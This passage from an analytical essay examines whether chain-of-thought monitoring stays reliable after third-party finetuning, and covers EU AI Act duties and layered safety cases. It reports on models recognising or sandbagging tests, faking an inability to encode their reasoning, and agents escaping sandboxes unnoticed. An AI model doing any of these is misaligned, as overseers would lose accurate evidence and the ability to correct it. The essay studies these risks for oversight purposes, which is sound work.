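With 300 tests and a model that recognises 90% of them, the bound is 10% instead of 1%, because only about 30 tests were informative. If the model recognises every test, the result supports no bound, however many tests the deployer runs. The deployer usually won't know what fraction of the tests the model recognises.

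An ordinary adapter probably gives a model no reason to deceive its testers, but familiarity with the test questions could still distort the results. Public test questions can end up in finetuning data, and a model might learn to mention hints in well-known formats but not in others. Repeating a question also adds no evidence if the model always treats it the same way, so 300 tests made up of 30 questions asked ten times each would be worth only 30 independent tests.

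Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. Schulz thinks current models might already be able to fake an inability to encode their reasoning at nearly every stage of testing, and knows of no validated way to prevent this. Making tests look like real work is a partial remedy. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI replays records of its staff's coding sessions to see how a new model tends to behave. A deployer could do the same with its own logs if it has permission to use its customers' data.

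### What EU law asks of a finetuner

Someone who finetunes a model has few duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that normally starts at $10^{23}$ floating-point operations of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

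Cheap adapters fall far below this threshold. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 million tokens takes about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The lowest possible threshold, a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, is about 23,000 times as much. Reaching it by finetuning Qwen3-8B at Tinker's July 2026 rate would cost about $305,000. The threshold is higher for any model whose developer used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

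The compute threshold is only a guide. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A finetuner who destroyed a powerful model's monitorability might meet that test without using much compute. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

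Even a finetuner who became a provider would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data. This would help a deployer notice that the training examples contained no reasoning traces, but the finetuner would not have to measure how the training affected the model's traces.

A deployer can't count on documents from the original developer. The EU AI Act normally requires model providers to give information about training and capabilities to companies that build on their models, but it exempts many free and open-source models. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks from the models' use, arguably including the foreseeable effects of finetuning.

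The Commission set a high compute threshold so that companies could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden, and requiring full documentation for a $13 adapter would be excessive. But compute is a poor guide to the risk to oversight. In METR's experiment, a few cents' worth of training tripled models' control over their reasoning.

The UK has so far preferred shared practice to legal duties. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help developers agree on technical methods that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to mandate requirements. OpenAI wants developers to adopt common safety checks before they build models beyond agreed limits, starting with a check on monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open both the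 threshold and the evidence a developer would need to pass. A check on the developer's model would in any case provide little evidence about an adapter that someone trains later.

### How much weight to give the trace

One option is to keep relying on CoT monitoring and retest monitorability after every finetune. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards and use them in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. A company could likewise keep using its old adapter until the new one passes the test.

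The best argument for this approach is that traces contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. If OpenAI's statement about the July break-in is correct, more than a day's warning was available in text that the agents were already producing. Large losses of monitorability also take little effort to detect, and the repair experiments suggest that deployers can reverse some of them. The approach works best for known behaviours in a limited job, where the deployer can build realistic tests.

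Testing works less well when nobody knows what to test for. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how monitorable a model must be before its safety can depend on a monitor. How accurate the monitor must be depends on what happens after an alarm. A monitor with many false alarms may be adequate if the system can generate another answer, but not if each alarm interrupts a person.

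A safety case can also treat the trace as one of several layers of protection. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI combines alignment of the model itself, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers within the monitoring: probes on internal activations, then a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, and finally a human response.

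The main attraction of monitoring actions is that they remain visible even if an adapter empties the chain-of-thought trace. Suppose an action monitor misses 30% of harmful acts and a trace monitor misses 10%. Together they miss only 3% if their errors are independent, but may miss as many as 10% if both find the same cases difficult. Once an adapter removes the traces, the combined miss rate rises to 30%. A safety case that claimed 3% would then be wrong by a factor of ten, but a claim of 30%, based on the action monitor alone, would still hold.

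The cautious claim may not be good enough, however. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but is insufficient by itself. AISI's December tests support this view, since nearly half of one model's completed escapes from the weakest sandbox went unnoticed. The May report, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, also concludes that methods for reading a model's internals aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. It recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, preserve those properties by design, and invest in alternatives.

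A stricter option is to give the trace no credit in the safety case for any model that a third party has modified. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn of "a false sense of safety" where a model doesn't need to think out loud, since harmful reasoning may then take place entirely in its activations. A readable trace can reassure people more than it should, and a safety claim that lapses with every new adapter is hard to rely on. *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀* (張恭銘, 2026) reports a similar view from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that transparent reasoning is important but not enough, and that the most trustworthy system is one that can run safely even when nobody can fully trust the model.

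This option is also simple to enforce. The deployer has to show that the system would be safe even if the trace were blank, perhaps by limiting what the model can access. A regulator or customer then doesn't have to judge whether 300 tests were realistic or whether the model recognised them as tests. This seems the right standard for an adapter of unknown origin with access to sensitive systems.

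But it would give up too much if applied to every modified model. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. Finetuning makes accountability harder still, because the developer, the finetuner or the deployer may be at fault. After the July break-in, investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Without such records, they would have difficulty establishing whether an adapter had caused a failure or only failed to prevent it.

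If traces were given no weight as evidence in a safety case, companies would also lose a reason to preserve them with methods that reduce accuracy somewhat, such as masking the loss.
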